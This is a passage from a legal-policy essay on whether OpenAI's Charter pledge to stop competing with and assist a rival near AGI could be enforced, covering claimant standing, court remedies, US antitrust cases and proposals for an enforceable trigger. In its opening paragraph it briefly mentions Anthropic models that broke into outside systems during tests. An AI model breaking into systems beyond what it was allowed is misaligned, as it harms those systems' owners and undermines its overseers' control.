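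OpenAI's public statements would make it hard for the company to argue that Anthropic is careless about safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, then said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google to "prioritize safety" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). But OpenAI could point to the Anthropic models that broke into outside systems during tests. It could more easily dispute that Anthropic is "value-aligned", because the Charter doesn't specify which values it means.

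#### What OpenAI would have to do

"Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI must stop training more capable models, stop releasing them, or stop selling ChatGPT. OpenAI's stated worry was a race to build AGI, so the most natural reading is that it would stop training such models but could keep selling existing products.

"Assist" is vaguer than "stop competing", since OpenAI could share safety research, lend computing power, send staff or merge with the rival. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reports that OpenAI's board approached Amodei about a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, while trying to persuade him to replace Altman, but the idea didn't get very far. The board wanted a new chief executive, so this is not an example of the clause in use. But it shows that a rival may not want OpenAI's help, and a court hearing a case against OpenAI could not make the rival accept it.

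### Has a rival already triggered the clause?

The argument that a rival has met the Charter's condition for assistance is easiest to make about Anthropic. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge within two years, by late 2026 or early 2027. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $800 billion by April 2026, on a par with OpenAI. OpenAI's claim to have "overtaken" Anthropic that September also suggests that Anthropic had been ahead.

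This falls well short of proof. Anthropic predicted when powerful AI would emerge, not that Anthropic would build it, and its definition differed from the Charter's. A company's valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn, which may have little to do with how close it is to AGI. OpenAI's boast in September suggests that any lead Anthropic had was brief.

OpenAI could also reply that the clause was written for a different situation. Altman said in May 2025 that OpenAI had once expected a single AGI project to dominate but now expected many. If several labs are equally close, it is unclear which one OpenAI should help, and helping one would not end the race among the others. That is a good practical objection, but OpenAI's stated reason for the clause still applies, because a race among five labs leaves no more time for safety precautions than a race between two.

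In its statement on the completed restructuring, Not For Private Gain wrote that the mission might require OpenAI not to compete in some circumstances, and asked OpenAI to disclose how it would put the Charter's stop-and-assist clause into practice. It did not allege there that those circumstances had arrived. For now, asking for a plan is more useful than arguing that OpenAI should act on the clause, because without a plan nobody outside OpenAI can tell what would trigger the clause.

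### Five possible claimants

The table applies the rules on standing and the 2025 agreements to the hypothetical case.

| Claimant | Standing | Legal basis | What it would have to prove | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | Very unlikely | None in the Charter; outsiders probably can't enforce the California memorandum | That OpenAI made a promise to the rival itself, and that the rival relied on it | None, or repayment of what it lost by relying on the promise |
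| A donor | Only over their own gift | Charitable trust or a gift agreement | That they gave the money for work under the Charter and OpenAI used it for something else | Restoring the money to its purpose |
| A former employee | Only for their own loss | Promissory fraud, or possibly an implied contract | That OpenAI used the clause to recruit them and did not intend to keep it | Money |
| A PBC shareholder | Yes, with 2% of the shares | The directors' duty to balance interests | That no sensible director would have kept competing | A ruling on a particular decision, at best |
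| An attorney general | Yes | The memorandum, for California; charity law, for both states | That directors ignored the clause or rejected it for an improper reason | Records, a new decision, or new directors |

The rival has the most to gain from the clause but almost no way to enforce it. It would have a stronger case if OpenAI had dealt with it directly. For example, if OpenAI assured the rival in writing that it would honour the clause, and the rival shared valuable safety research relying on that assurance, the rival could bring a promissory estoppel claim. Even then, a judge would be more likely to compensate the rival for the research than to order OpenAI to help it build AGI.

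Shareholders might be more likely to sue if OpenAI *did* act on the clause, because investors who had paid for a leading AI company would see it give up its lead. The directors would have a good defence if they treated this as a safety decision, because on safety they may consider only the mission.

An attorney general could use the same rule against directors who refused to act. OpenAI put the clause in the Charter's section on long-term safety and justified it by the need for safety precautions, so the state could argue that deciding whether to stop competing is a safety issue. Directors would have broken the rule if the board's minutes showed that they rejected the clause because OpenAI would lose customers.

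OpenAI would argue that how hard to compete is a business decision. The Safety and Security Committee could weaken that argument by taking up the question, because the rule covers everything the committee decides. But in the hypothetical case, the directors never discussed the clause, so there would be no record of an improper reason. The state would have to argue that ignoring a published principle was itself a breach, and the memorandum's loose wording would make that difficult.

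The directors could also refuse for reasons tied to the mission. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and it promised in the Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Directors could honestly conclude that leaving one rival to build AGI alone would concentrate power more than continuing to compete. Even a judge who disagreed would probably let that decision stand.

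### Why a judge would not order OpenAI to help

Courts are reluctant to order a company to do something complicated over a long period. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket company had closed a loss-making branch despite promising in its lease to keep it open. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, refused to make the company reopen it, partly because the parties might keep returning to court to argue about whether the shop was being run properly. American courts have the same concern. An AI laboratory would be much harder to supervise than a supermarket, since a judge can at least see whether a supermarket is open.

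A judge could more easily order OpenAI to *stop* a specific activity, such as training a particular model. But the judge would need a basis in the clause for choosing that activity, and OpenAI did not list any activities there.

An order to assist would face further objections under section 3390 of California's Civil Code. The section bars courts from ordering a party to perform personal services, so OpenAI's researchers could not be made to work for the rival. It also bars courts from ordering a party to do something it has no lawful power to do, which would matter if the arrangement broke competition law.

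The state might ask the court only to order OpenAI to negotiate with the rival. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins U.S.A.* (2002), a California appeals court held that a contract to negotiate can be enforceable even when a contract to agree is not. But a plaintiff suing over a broken promise to negotiate can recover only what they spent in relying on it, which for California would be very little.

### Would competition law allow the deal?

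The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to leave a market or give away its research, but it risks violating the Act if it agrees with a competitor to do so. OpenAI could therefore carry out some of the clause unilaterally, but the "case-by-case agreements" would be risky.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). Two companies had sold competing courses for the Georgia bar exam until one agreed to leave the state and license its materials to the other for a share of the revenue. The price then rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face. A stop-and-assist agreement might look much the same, since OpenAI would stop competing and hand its technology to the remaining competitor.

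OpenAI could argue that it was acting for safety, not to raise prices. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding and claimed that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a group cannot defend a restraint on trade by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The reasoning behind the clause is close to the engineers' argument. OpenAI would do better to present any deal as a research partnership with a few necessary limits on competition, because courts weigh the benefits of such partnerships against their harm to competition.

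#### The dispute over a slowdown

AI companies already face this problem. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they said would make their subscriptions less valuable.

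The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, because executives can publicly agree with an essay without making a deal. If OpenAI agreed to stop competing with a rival and assist it, a challenger could prove the agreement more easily, because the two companies would have signed a contract.

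US officials seem unwilling to help AI companies coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to do so. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

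Some lawyers think the companies have more freedom than this suggests. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes allow collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks its contributors whether existing law can already accommodate an agreement to slow down. But sharing safety research is much easier to defend than ceasing to compete, so a route that allows the "assist" part of the clause may not allow the "stop" part.

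California could not remove the antitrust problem by requiring the deal. The Supreme Court held in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) that states can shield private agreements from federal antitrust law only under a clearly stated policy and with active state supervision. A sentence about a website in a memorandum would be very unlikely to meet that test. OpenAI would also have to consider European competition law, from which the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, according to Constantin.

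OpenAI now favours a different way to limit the race. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on shared limits and adopt safeguards before each increase in capability. This would avoid leaving one rival in front, but competitors would still have to agree on how fast to develop their products.

### What an attorney general could realistically seek

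The attorney general should start by seeking records. California could use its regular meetings with OpenAI to ask whether the company tracks rivals' progress towards AGI, who would decide that a rival was close, and whether the board has ever discussed the clause. It could then use its powers over charities to demand the forecasts and minutes. Antitrust law would not prevent this, because OpenAI would be giving information to a regulator, not a competitor.

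If the records showed that nobody had considered the clause, the state could ask for a written decision with reasons. Not For Private Gain similarly proposes that the Safety and Security Committee document important decisions as it makes them. A judge could order a written decision without deciding whether the rival was close to AGI. The directors might still choose to compete, but the state could compare their reasons with their forecasts and their statements to investors. They would have a serious problem if they told investors that OpenAI was behind and told the state that it was ahead.

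Replacing directors would be more drastic. The nonprofit can remove PBC directors, and Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general can intervene if the nonprofit fails to remove those who undermine the mission. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC board, so they would be judging their own board. The state might instead ask a court to remove some of the nonprofit's directors. Section 5223 of California's Corporations Code allows this for dishonesty or gross abuse of authority, but not for honest disagreement about the clause. OpenAI would probably object that the section doesn't cover a Delaware corporation.

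### How to make the clause enforceable

OpenAI could fix many of these problems by rewriting the clause and putting it in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The directors would then have a duty to follow it, and a future board could not remove it by editing a web page. The change would need a shareholder vote. Because the nonprofit held only 26% of the shares after the restructuring, other investors would have to approve a rule that might cost them a great deal. That vote would be easier to win before a rival was close to building AGI.

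The new version would need a trigger that a court could check. For example, the clause might apply when a panel of five independent forecasters put a rival's chance of building AGI within two years above 50% in two consecutive quarters. The clause should also define AGI with a list of tasks and a rule for counting them, and make clear whether the rival must be ahead of OpenAI. The panel could still be wrong, but a judge would only have to check the panel's finding.

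Someone also has to decide whether the rival is trustworthy enough for OpenAI to assist. The Safety and Security Committee is the obvious choice, because it belongs to the nonprofit and can already halt a release. For this decision, OpenAI could exclude members who sit on the PBC's board or own shares in the company. In November 2025, Kolter was the only committee member not on the PBC's board, so the nonprofit would probably have to appoint more independent members first.

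OpenAI should also separate what it would do alone from what would require an agreement with another company. It could promise to pause training runs above a certain size and publish its safety research as soon as the committee found that the trigger applied. It could then ask antitrust regulators to review any plan to share computing power or staff. A court would have a definite promise to enforce while the companies and regulators worked out that plan.

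Finally, OpenAI would need to warn the attorneys general before the trigger applied. A notice duty could require it to notify both states within 30 days of the panel's estimate for any rival passing 40%, and to include its own forecast. The duty should also cover changes to the clause, which are not on the notice list in the California memorandum.
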